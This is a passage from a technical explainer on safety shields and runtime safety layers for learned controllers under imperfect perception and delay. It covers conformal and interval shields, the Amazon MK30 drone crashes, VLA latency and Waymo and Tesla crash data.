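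The shield allows an action only if every list that could result still leaves a way to stay safe and reach the goal. It requires the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

The drone on the three-column grid shows how strict this rule can be. In column A the drone can only go straight, while in column B the only safe action is to shift left. If its position sensor fails and its history shows only that it is in either A3 or B3, no action is both available and safe in both cells, so the shield cannot allow any. If the drone had no column sensor, the shield would not let it take off from row 1, because any safe first move could end in either A2 or B2.

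A shield that only avoids harm can lead the system into such a dead end. Also requiring a route to the goal rules out these dead ends in advance, provided that the model includes exactly the transitions that can occur. If the model omits a real transition, or wrongly treats a reading as impossible in the true state, the true state can disappear from the list of possible states and the safety guarantee fails. Including transitions that never happen is less dangerous, because it makes a shield that only avoids harm more cautious but not unsafe.

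In the paper's experiments, controllers that received the list of states the system might be in, but had no shield, still made unsafe choices because the list doesn't show where an action will lead.

### Calibrated lists of states

Cameras create a difficulty for this approach. A neural network that estimates position from images may occasionally give almost any answer, so ruling out only impossible states leaves a very long list. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction to shorten it. They take images with known positions and set a cutoff so that the list for a new image contains the true position with, say, 95% probability. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe for every position on the list:

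allowed(o) = the actions that are safe in every s in C(o),

where o is the image and C(o) is its list of positions.

The researchers tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. The network sorted camera images into 15 combinations of sideways position and heading. The robot failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far, and got stuck if the shield allowed no action. They recorded which lists the network produced for each true position, then calculated the probability of each outcome over 1 to 30 steps.

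Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the lists longer. The robot failed less often but got stuck much more often. At 95%, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that relied on the network's single best guess. At the higher settings it completed fewer, and failures fell partly because some runs stopped early.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds only when conditions resemble those of the calibration data, and the shield can change the conditions the robot meets by changing where it goes. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and recalibrating, possibly several times, but they had not yet tested this.

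#### Coverage over a whole run

A 95% guarantee for each image is much weaker over a whole run. If misses are independent, the probability that the list contains the true position at all of 100 steps is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

With 99% coverage at each step, coverage for the whole run is 37%, and with 99.5% it is 61%. Coverage of 95% for the whole run would require about 99.95% at each step, which would make the lists even longer.

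A miss leads to an accident only if the shield also allows an action that is unsafe in the true position, the controller chooses it, and the system fails to recover. Suppose that one miss in 20 leads to an unsafe action and one unsafe action in ten leads to a crash. With a miss rate of 0.05 per step, the crash risk at each step is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000, and the risk over 100 steps is about 2.5%. The one-in-20 and one-in-ten rates are invented, and a real system would need measurements of both.

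Misses are also unlikely to be independent. Consecutive images look alike, so glare that causes one miss may keep causing misses for several seconds. With the same overall miss rate, more runs may then have no misses, but in the other runs the vehicle has less chance to recover between misses.

### Weighing the possible states

A list of possible states treats a state with a probability of 49% the same as one with a probability of 0.01%. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, keep the probabilities and account for the uncertainty in estimating them from limited data. If a network recognises a position correctly in 160 of 200 test images, the natural estimate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 85%, so their shield uses the whole interval.

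Their worked example has two states. In taxiway terms, suppose the aircraft is either on the centreline or to the left of it, and steering left is safe only from the centreline. Before the next image, the probability p of being on the centreline is between 40% and 60%. The network then reports "centreline". It gives this answer 70% to 90% of the time when the aircraft is there (w₁), and 20% to 40% of the time when it is to the left (w₂). The updated probability is

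p′ = p w₁ / (p w₁ + (1 − p) w₂).

The probability that steering left is safe is 54% with the least favourable values, 87% with the most favourable, and 73% with the middle of each interval. If the shield requires a 60% probability that an action is safe, a version with single estimates will allow the aircraft to steer left, while the interval version will block it because 54% is below the threshold.

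Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a model of a taxiing aircraft, with 200 runs of 20 steps for each setting. The table shows each shield at the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and full history | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Single estimates and full history | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

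The shield that tracks every possible state blocked almost every run from the start, because the network's errors left too many states possible. The interval shield was more useful, but its failure rate of one run in four is far too high for a real aircraft. Some of its advantage may also be luck, because that rate came from its best threshold, 90%, and failures rose to 43.5% at 85% and 34% at 95%.

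Like conformal coverage, the interval shield's guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. With a 90% threshold, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, although 74.5% of the test runs did not fail. The guarantee also requires the intervals to contain the network's true error rates, so it no longer applies if fog changes those rates after the engineers have measured them.

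In a separate comparison using different perception data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed 2%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. When the researchers instead chose the settings that completed the most runs, the conformal shield completed 25% and failed in about three quarters. The version with single estimates completed 38%.

The harm from getting stuck depends on the machine. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and call a person, so an operator might accept many stuck runs to avoid one collision. A drone in flight can do this only if it can hover or land safely without the failed sensor.

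The quality of the readings mattered more than the choice of shield. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the readings almost identified the true state, and every shield completed 97% to 99% of runs without getting stuck. In a grid with 50 states but only three possible readings, the interval shield failed in 6% of runs and got stuck in 80%. The interval calculation was also too slow to use on the two largest models, which had 82 and 344 states.

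### Two drones that cut their engines in flight

On December 16, 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone was about to land at the company's test range in Oregon when it cut power to all six propellers, 217 feet (66 m) above the ground. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m). False readings from the lidar, a laser distance sensor, had caused the software to register that the drones had landed, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a Bloomberg report based on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board. A recent software update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain.

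The role of the rain is in dispute. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. A copy of the NTSB record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. In all the accounts, a false altitude reading led to the loss of power. None describes the landing software as learned, so the crashes are evidence about sensors, not learned controllers.

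Amazon's previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that pushed in when they touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors detected one. A false lidar reading in mid-air would not have been enough, because neither prong would have been pushed in. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the prongs might have prevented the crashes.

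Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. The company said it had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 is safer and more reliable than the MK27. It also said the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so one false lidar reading cannot cause a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025. The MK30 now makes nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Amazon figures in CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*.

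How much a vote among sensors helps depends on what can make several of them fail together. Suppose each of three sensors falsely reports a landing once in 1,000 flights, and the errors are independent. The probability that at least two give false reports on the same flight is about 3 in a million. If a shared cause makes two of them give false reports once in 10,000 flights, the risk is more than 30 times as high. Three copies of the same lidar running the same update could easily share such a cause, and the two crashes four minutes apart suggest that the fault was not a random defect in one unit. A contact switch can jam, but it works on a different principle, so a laser error cannot make it close.

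A safety layer that took its altitude from the same lidar would have approved the shutdown, because cutting power is safe on the ground. An independent altitude sensor could have revealed a conflict with the lidar reading. A check against earlier readings might also have helped if the reported altitude had jumped, since a drone cannot descend 66 m in a tenth of a second. It would be less useful against an error that built up slowly.

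When sensor readings conflict, the layer can also take into account how much harm each mistake would do. Leaving the propellers running for a few seconds after landing wastes power and may endanger someone nearby. Stopping them at 66 m destroys the drone and could kill someone below. A drone that has already dropped its package and is returning to an empty landing pad should therefore need much stronger evidence to stop its propellers than to keep them turning.

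## Delayed observations and late actions

An accurate sensor reading can still cause a crash if it arrives too late. If a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 4 m/s and acts on a distance reading that is half a second old, it is 2 m closer to the wall than the reading indicates.

As a vehicle approaches a wall, a late reading, unlike a noisy one, always overstates the gap. Consecutive late readings are also consistent with one another, so they look correct. Averaging reduces noise but makes the error from delay worse, because it mixes in even older readings. The software can correct most of this error if it has the reading's age and a record of how the vehicle has moved since.

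### Where delay comes from

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) distinguishes observation delay (before the state reaches the controller), inference delay (while the controller computes an action), and execution delay (before the action takes effect). Only their sum matters for choosing an action, so a vehicle needs the same gap whether its scanner reports half a second late or its brakes respond half a second late.

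*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) lists common causes of delay. Networks take time to carry data, large motors and heavy arms take time to overcome inertia, and filters that remove sensor noise have to wait for more readings. Some delays are deliberate, such as waiting for a safety check before a chemical plant changes its settings.

### How slow large robot models are

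Vision-language-action models often take longer to run than one control step, so they plan a sequence of movements at a time. If the robot waits for each new plan, it keeps pausing. It can continue with the old plan while the new one is computed, but then the new plan is based on an outdated image by the time it arrives.

Most of the delay can come from interpreting the scene. In tests reported in *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the part of the model that processed the images and instruction took about 319 ms, while the part that produced the movements took under 5 ms.

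Agouzoul (2026) lists estimated delays for π0 and measures the delay of a smaller model, SmolVLA, in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The table also includes measurements from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) and *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026).

| Model | Hardware | Delay per plan |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | data-centre chip, no network | 3 ms (estimate) |
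| π0 | RTX 4090 graphics card | 31 ms (estimate) |
| π0 | Jetson Thor, a chip for robots | 53 ms (estimate) |
| π0 | slow cloud server over 4G | 273 ms (estimate) |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | RTX 4090 | 80 ms (measured) |
| π0.5 | RTX 3080 | 221 ms (measured) |
| SmolVLA | RTX 3090 | 405 ms (measured) |

The estimates assume that the software makes good use of the chip, which may be why they are so much lower than the measurements. The models and chips also differ, so an engineer would need to measure the delay on the robot itself.

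Even without inference delay, the later movements in a plan are based on an old image. The robot in Liu and Thapa Magar's tests made a new plan every half second, so its movements were based on images up to 450 ms old. With an inference delay of 400 ms, the images were between 400 and 850 ms old. *FASTER* (2026) points out that researchers working on real-time control have mostly tried to make the transitions between plans smoother and have often overlooked reaction time. A robot can move smoothly and still respond late when somebody reaches in front of it.

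### What delay does to success and safety

Liu and Thapa Magar ran π0.5 on ten simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each combination of five delays and four camera positions. They counted a safety violation if the robot moved an object that wasn't part of the task by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg.

| Camera | Inference delay | Success | Safety violations |
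|---|---|---|---|
| Training position | none | 97% | 4.5% |
| Training position | 400 ms | 92% | 8% |
| Rotated by 60° | none | 57% | 21.5% |
| Rotated by 60° | 400 ms | 6% | 58.5% |

Delay alone added 3.5 percentage points to the violation rate, and the camera change alone added 17. If the effects added up, the combined rate would be 25%, but it was 58.5%. In one run, the robot completed the task safely with either change alone. With both, it knocked a bowl that wasn't part of the task 19 cm across the table and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

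One explanation is that each change uses up part of a safety margin, and harm occurs only when none is left. Testing new camera positions only on a fast computer, and delay only with the usual camera position, would miss the dangerous combination. The plans also became less consistent as the camera moved. But for a given camera position, the runs with the least consistent plans were not the ones that delay harmed most, so a detector of inconsistent plans could not reliably identify the most harmed runs. These results cover only one model, in simulation.

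Chen and colleagues found that, even in familiar scenes, delaying commands by five steps left models with only 16% to 45% of their undisturbed success rate. This result may differ from Liu and Thapa Magar's because their robot skipped the movements whose time had passed, while Chen and colleagues delayed the commands themselves.

Agouzoul compared four ways to reduce the effect of delay on SmolVLA. The table shows approximate success rates on the LIBERO tasks for the version of each method that did best at the longest delay.

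| Method | No delay | 20 steps of delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 10–12% |
| Fit the new plan to movements already under way | 75% | 20% |
| Train the model to continue such movements | 57% | 33% |
| Predict where the robot will be when the plan starts | about 60% | 56% |
| Correct each movement using the latest image | 70% | 58% |

The last method adds a small network that runs at every step, so the robot can respond to new images while the large model is still computing. The prediction method may do worse on a real robot, because its training in this comparison used the robot's true future positions rather than predicted ones.

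A safety layer that checks every action against fresh readings avoids the large model's delay. A late plan may lead to more overrides, but the layer's guarantee depends on its own delay, which can also be substantial. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a barrier-function filter that takes an average of 49 ms per step on a robot with 50 ms steps, so some steps may exceed the limit. Finding and identifying objects takes about 38 ms, and calculating the safe action takes about 11 ms.

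### Stopping with an old reading

Suppose the safety layer receives a reading of the vehicle's speed and its distance from the wall τ seconds late. The vehicle was travelling at speed v, may have accelerated at up to c since then, and can brake at a. The reported gap must be at least

vτ + cτ²/2 + (v + cτ)²/(2a).

The first two terms add up to the distance it may have covered since the reading, and the last term is the distance it needs to stop from the speed it may have reached.

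A vehicle moving at v = 4 m/s and braking at a = 2 m/s² needs 4 m to stop if there is no delay. With a delay of 0.5 s at constant speed, it covers 2 m before it brakes and needs 6 m in total. If it may have been accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay, it could have covered 2.25 m and reached 5 m/s, and it would then need another 6.25 m to stop. The required gap is then 8.5 m, more than twice the distance needed without delay.

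The layer can narrow this range by remembering the actions it has already sent.

| Action during the last 0.5 s | Distance covered | Current speed | Required gap in the old reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 1.75 m | 3 m/s | 4 m |
| Holding speed | 2 m | 4 m/s | 6 m |
| Accelerating | 2.25 m | 5 m/s | 8.5 m |
| Unknown | up to 2.25 m | up to 5 m/s | 8.5 m |

A layer without this memory must always require 8.5 m. If the layer has a record that the vehicle has been braking, it can require only 4 m, the same as with no delay, because the vehicle has already started to stop.

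Some learned controllers use the same idea. *VLASH* (2025) starts with the robot's last measured position, adds the movements it has already been commanded to make, and plans from the result. The robot's commands can't be used to work out how other people have moved, though. If a pedestrian can walk 1 m in half a second, the safety layer has to allow for an extra metre of movement in any direction for every half second of delay.

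### Building a shield that allows for delay

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* introduced shields for delayed readings in 2023. It used an algorithm that Martin Fränzle and several co-authors had published in 2018.

The algorithm first solves the ordinary safety game, as if the shield could observe the current state. It then assumes that readings are one step old, so the shield has information about the previous state and the action already sent, but not about how the environment responded. The algorithm lists every state that could have followed and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

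For longer delays, the shield keeps a queue of pending actions. If s is the last observed state and a₁ to a_d are the d actions sent since, the rule is

allowed_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) = the actions in allowed_{d−1}(s′; a₂, …, a_d) for every s′ that can follow s after a₁.

Even one step of delay can leave the drone on the three-column grid with no safe action. If the last reading places it in A2 and it has already received the command to go straight, it may now be in A3, or a gust may have pushed it into B3. As with the failed position sensor, no action is safe in both cells. A drone last seen in B2 that is already shifting left has the same problem. A2 and B2 are therefore safe with current readings but not with readings one step old. The same is true of the cells below them.

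The problem would disappear if a drone in column A treated "left" as "straight". It could then always send "left" and stay in columns A and B, however old its readings were. A delay is therefore easier to handle when one action is safe in many states.

After each round, the algorithm discards the lost states and increases the delay by one step. Discarding them is safe because older readings cannot make a lost state winnable. Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* that a controller that can win with a given delay can also win with any shorter one.

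#### The cost of longer delays

Long delays require much more computation because each state must be combined with every possible queue of actions. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, each state has 3³ = 27 possible queues. With 25 actions and the same delay, it has 15,625. According to the 2023 paper, the algorithm's worst-case computation grows as the number of states raised to the power of the delay. Discarding lost states early makes the algorithm much faster in practice.

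#### Choosing a replacement action

If the shield blocks an action and several others are safe, it needs a rule for choosing among them. The paper tests two rules, each based on a different measure. The controllability of a state is the longest delay, up to a chosen limit, under which a shield could still keep the system safe from that state. Its robustness is the smallest number of steps in which the system could reach an unsafe state. Since the shield has no observation of the current state, it averages the chosen measure over all the states that could result from each action and picks the action with the highest average.

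The researchers compared the rules in a simulated game in which a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. Each result is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay | Treasures, robustness rule | Treasures, controllability rule | Interventions, robustness rule | Interventions, controllability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 41.3 | 91 | 85 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 33.9 | 108 | 96 |
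| 2 steps | 31.5 | 31.8 | 114 | 107 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 27.5 | 122 | 123 |

With a three-step delay, the robot collected about a third fewer treasures under either rule, because it had to keep further away from the child's last known position. The two rules usually chose the same action, and robustness takes much less computation.

### Tests in a driving simulator

The same researchers tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. They used its standard automated driver, modified to drive more recklessly, rather than a learned controller, so these tests provide evidence only about the shields.

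In the first scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights. The shield controlled only one of them and had to avoid a collision whatever the other did. Its model used time steps of 0.5 s, positions 2 m apart and speeds 1 m/s apart. Each car could accelerate, coast or brake. In the second scenario, a car approached a crosswalk, and a pedestrian could move up to 1 m in any direction at each time step. The researchers made the model cautious by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power.

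The shield made the car brake earlier as the delay increased. With longer delays, it also switched on and off several times during one approach, because it kept responding to possible dangerous behaviour by the other car, which often did not occur. None of the tested scenarios ended in a safety violation, but there were too few to estimate a crash rate.

| Delay | Time to build the shield, two cars | Time to build the shield, pedestrian |
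|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (1 step) | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1 s (2 steps) | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s (3 steps) | 167 s | 119 s |

This calculation runs before the car drives, so 167 seconds is acceptable. The growth is more worrying, because each of the last two steps multiplied the time for the two-car case by about 3.5. At that rate, eight steps would take about a day to compute, though they span only 400 ms for a robot that acts every 50 ms.

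The pedestrian tests also exposed gaps in the guarantee, as the system occasionally entered states in which the shield had no permitted action. The researchers attribute this to *discretisation*, the rounding of continuous quantities to fit the model. A car travelling at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in half a second, but a model with positions 2 m apart can only record a move of 0 or 2 m. The real car can therefore reach a state that the model had ruled out. A finer grid reduces the error but adds states. Halving the position spacing for both cars makes the two-car model about four times as large.

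### What later work added

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended the method to shields that remember only some of their pending actions. This reduces the number of queues but makes the shield more cautious. If the delay is d steps and the shield remembers the last m actions, it can guarantee safety only from states at least

d − m + 1

steps away from any lost state. With a delay of three steps, a shield that remembers one action needs a distance of three steps, while one that remembers all three needs only one. The forgotten actions could have been anything, just as a vehicle that forgets whether it was braking has to assume that it was accelerating.

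The thesis also gives a tighter estimate of the computation required, which grows exponentially with the number of remembered actions rather than the number of states. It describes the method as not yet ready for today's technology. The shields can be too cautious, and their behaviour is undefined if the real system does something the model does not cover.

Larsen and Zimmermann extended delayed games from fixed steps to continuous time. They proved that no algorithm can solve every such game if the number of pending actions is unlimited. If the number is limited, an algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time is doubly exponential.

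Their conveyor-belt example shows why uncertainty can matter more than delay. A box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, and the controller must schedule a push 13 or 22 seconds in advance. A box arriving at the drilling station must go through drilling and painting before it reaches the piston. It is certain to be at the piston between 20 and 24 seconds later, so the controller can schedule the push for 22 seconds. If the box instead spends 6 to 10 seconds at each station, it may leave the piston after 18 seconds or not arrive until 20, so there is no time when the controller can be sure the box will be there.

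Barrier-function filters can handle delay without a list of queues. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) uses the actions already sent to predict the state in which the next action will take effect, then applies the safety condition to that state. The prediction is exact only if the filter's delay value and system model are correct. A second version adds a margin for prediction errors.

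### When the delay exceeds the assumed limit

A shield designed for a 0.5 s delay gives no guarantee at 0.8 s. Suppose the vehicle is holding 4 m/s and the shield begins to brake when the reported gap to the wall is 6 m. With an actual delay of 0.8 s, the vehicle covers 3.2 m before the brakes act. It then has 2.8 m left instead of the 4 m it needs to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s.

If engineers assumed a longer delay, the vehicle would have to keep a larger gap all the time. At constant speed, assuming a maximum delay of one second requires a gap of 8 m. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes a related approach that holds back every action until the maximum delay has passed. This makes the timing of each action predictable, but every action is as late as the slowest one. The paper instead proposes a learning method that adapts to varying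 delays.

A *timeout* protects against rare delays beyond the limit. If the newest reading is too old, or a component stops receiving messages, the system switches to a default action, usually a stop. The last approved action should have left enough room to stop, so the vehicle can follow its stored stopping plan without a new reading. This works only if the timeout triggers early enough that braking begins within the assumed delay.

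A short timeout can also cause unnecessary stops. If one reading in 100,000 is later than the limit and the vehicle receives ten a second, it will stop about once every three hours. The time stamp must record when the sensor took the measurement, because if the software stamps a reading when it arrives, old data delayed by a slow network can look new.

Both the safety monitor and the actuators need timeouts. In the research vehicle *ZeloS* (2025), a central monitor stops all the drive modules if it does not receive a safety-related message in time. Each drive module also stops by itself if it no longer receives commands from the main computer. This second timeout is needed because a broken connection could prevent the monitor's stop command from reaching the wheels.

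*Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Hoffmann et al., 2025) describes a more graduated system for a driverless race car. Every software module checks its inputs for timeouts, and the response depends on what has failed.

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Connection to the base station, or a non-critical module | Slow to a stop with the remaining software still working |
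| No valid planned path, or the car cannot follow it | Brake as hard as possible along a stored emergency path |
| Control or position software | Apply a fixed brake pressure and steer straight |

During a test on the Formula 1 track in Abu Dhabi, the software that reads the car's position and motion sensors crashed. The position estimate became unavailable, the controller stopped sending commands, and the car began an emergency stop. A programming error delayed the response because the decision software took two 20 ms cycles to reach the right state. At 75 m/s, a speed the team designed its software for, the car travels another 1.5 m before braking for each extra cycle. Sagmeister and colleagues estimate that without the error, the brakes would have come on about 20 ms after the first failure.

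A default stop also has limits. While the race car follows its stored emergency path, it accepts no new plans, so it cannot respond if another car moves into that path. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride and that cutting a robot's power may make it drop its load. Handing control to a person adds another delay. If the person might not act within the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait, such as standing on both feet or holding its load still.

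## The first months of deployment, before tuning on real data

A safety layer depends on measurements of how hard the vehicle can brake, how far off a distance reading can be and how late it can arrive. On a vehicle's first day in a new warehouse, those measurements and most of the controller's training data come from a simulator, a test track or someone else's building.

### Why the risk may be highest at the start

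A simulator is never exactly right, and reinforcement learning tends to use up any safety margin that brings no reward in simulation. For example, if the simulated brakes slow a vehicle by 2 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s, so the controller learns to start braking 4.1 m from a wall. If the real brakes manage only 1.8 m/s², stopping takes 4.44 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. It will crash this way on every such approach, even though it never crashed in simulation. An error this common shows up on the first day, so a short supervised trial will catch it.

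Rare situations are harder to catch. Suppose vehicles come across a pallet lying across an aisle once per 100,000 km on average. If these encounters are independent, the probability of never meeting one in d km is

e^(−d/100,000).

If a situation occurs at random, on average once every 100,000 km, there is a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)) that 50,000 km of tests will miss it. A fleet that drives 20,000 km a day will encounter it every five days on average, with a 75% chance of encountering it in the first week.

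Suppose there are also 200 kinds of rare situation, and each occurs once per 10 million km. The 50,000 km of tests will reveal about one of them. On the road, the fleet will meet a rare situation about every 50,000 km, and at first nearly all of them will be kinds that nobody has seen before. The table compares this fleet with one ten times as large, assuming that the developers need 30 days to fix each problem.

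| | 20,000 km a day | 200,000 km a day |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of situation at first | one every 2.5 days | four a day |
| Kinds still unmet after a year | 96 | probably none |
| Chance of meeting the same kind again before the fix | 6% | 45% |

A large fleet encounters unexpected problems sooner than a small one, but it is much more likely to repeat a failure while developers are working on a fix. This is a reason to expand the fleet slowly, even if the total number of unexpected problems stays the same.

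The developers don't yet have a good estimate of the failure rate. A vehicle that fails on average once every 20,000 km still has an 8% chance of completing 50,000 km of tests without a failure.

Crash rates don't necessarily fall over time, because companies often begin with low speeds, easy routes and a person on board, then remove these protections as they expand. Each new city or type of road also brings another period of early deployment. The recalls over closed freeway lanes, for example, came after Waymo had driven tens of millions of driverless miles on other streets.

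### Crash records from Waymo and Tesla

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Of 736 automated-vehicle crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, 159 met this standard, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver.

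| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.56 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference is 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Judging crashes from short written accounts is subjective, but the researchers included 39 doubtful cases in the total of 64, which raised Waymo's rate. With only the 25 clear cases, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate.

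The roads match less closely. Both sets of figures exclude freeways, but the human figures cover each whole urban area, while Waymo drove in only part of each. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage data by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this difference.

#### What two crashes in Austin can show

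Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, compared with the 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one crash fewer, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55% above.

Two crashes in Austin are consistent with a wide range of true crash rates. If the average number of crashes over the same distance were 0.24, two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 7.2, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these averages by 0.555 million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 13 crashes per million miles, or from 87% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Even if Waymo's cars were as safe in Austin as in the four cities overall, they would have had a 16% chance of two or more crashes there. The Austin figure is therefore not evidence either way about whether new deployments are more dangerous.

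By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles there, 84% below the rate of 3.25 for human drivers. Its rate corresponds to about 11 crashes, which puts the true reduction between roughly 71% and 92% if the human figure is exact. Crashes that set off an airbag were 90% less frequent. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes. At the human rate, about 3.6 would be expected, and the chance of having none would be about 3%.

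The figures of 4% more crashes and 84% fewer are based on different counts, so the change between them doesn't measure how much the cars improved. Teoh and colleagues found no injury crashes for Waymo in Austin in 2024, so comparing injury crashes alone would suggest that the cars later got worse. The human crash rates used for comparison also differ. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its figure is more than twice the 1.42 injury crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Waymo's recent rate would still be about 63% below their figure.

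The yearly totals are slightly better for detecting an early effect. Across all four cities, Waymo had 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. If the true rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The mix of cities and the software also changed between the two years.

#### Tesla's crashes in the same city

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes there, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Calculating a crash rate requires the mileage, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies other than Waymo don't provide their driverless mileage. Tesla's rate would be 28 crashes per million miles if its cars had driven 500,000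 miles, or seven if they had driven 2 million. Neither rate could be compared directly with Waymo's 1.28, because nobody has sorted Tesla's crashes by whether a person would have reported them.

It is also unclear whether the software or a person was driving in each crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was steering, with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In one, the monitor had asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In the other, the operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Such crashes add to the service's count but aren't evidence against its driving software. The count also leaves out any crashes that the software would have caused if a monitor had not intervened.

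Both companies' records describe each vehicle's performance as a whole, so a trip on which a safety layer prevented a crash looks the same as one on which nothing happened. To measure the layer's effect, researchers have to run the same learning method with and without it.

### Learning with and without a shield

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* makes this comparison in MiniGrid, a set of simple simulated worlds in which an agent moves around a grid. The controller starts with no training, as in the most extreme form of early deployment.

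In one test environment, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling in. The researchers trained it without a shield and with probabilistic shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training, which a developer who looked only at the reward could easily have missed.

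In the other world, an opponent patrols the grid and the agent must not get caught. The shield allowed no risk and assumed the opponent might make any move. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and the number of times it got caught rose steadily throughout training.

These results are averages over only five runs. The larger limitation is that the software generated the shield's model from the simulated world itself, so the model was correct from the first step, whereas a model of a new warehouse would start with errors.

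### The safety layer is new too

The safety layer is supposed to protect people while the controller is untuned, but at first the layer's own model is untuned too. The vehicle has to drive while that model is still wrong so that the developers can collect data to correct it.

Engineers can reduce this problem by starting with a safety game, whose model lists possible outcomes but needs no probabilities. They can make the list broad by assuming, for example, that a person may step out from behind any rack, but this makes the vehicle slower.

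The layer's numerical assumptions can also start out conservative. If the engineers expect the brakes to deliver 2 m/s² but haven't measured them on this floor, the layer can assume 1 m/s², which doubles the required gap. If the aisles are too short, the vehicle has to drive more slowly. With a 4 m gap, its speed limit is √(2 × 1 × 4), or about 2.8 m/s. The engineers can raise the braking figure after they have measured enough stops on the real floor.

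This approach makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. The engineers no longer need to know how likely a person is to step out, but they still need to anticipate hazards such as a rack falling over.

### Building a shield from a small dataset

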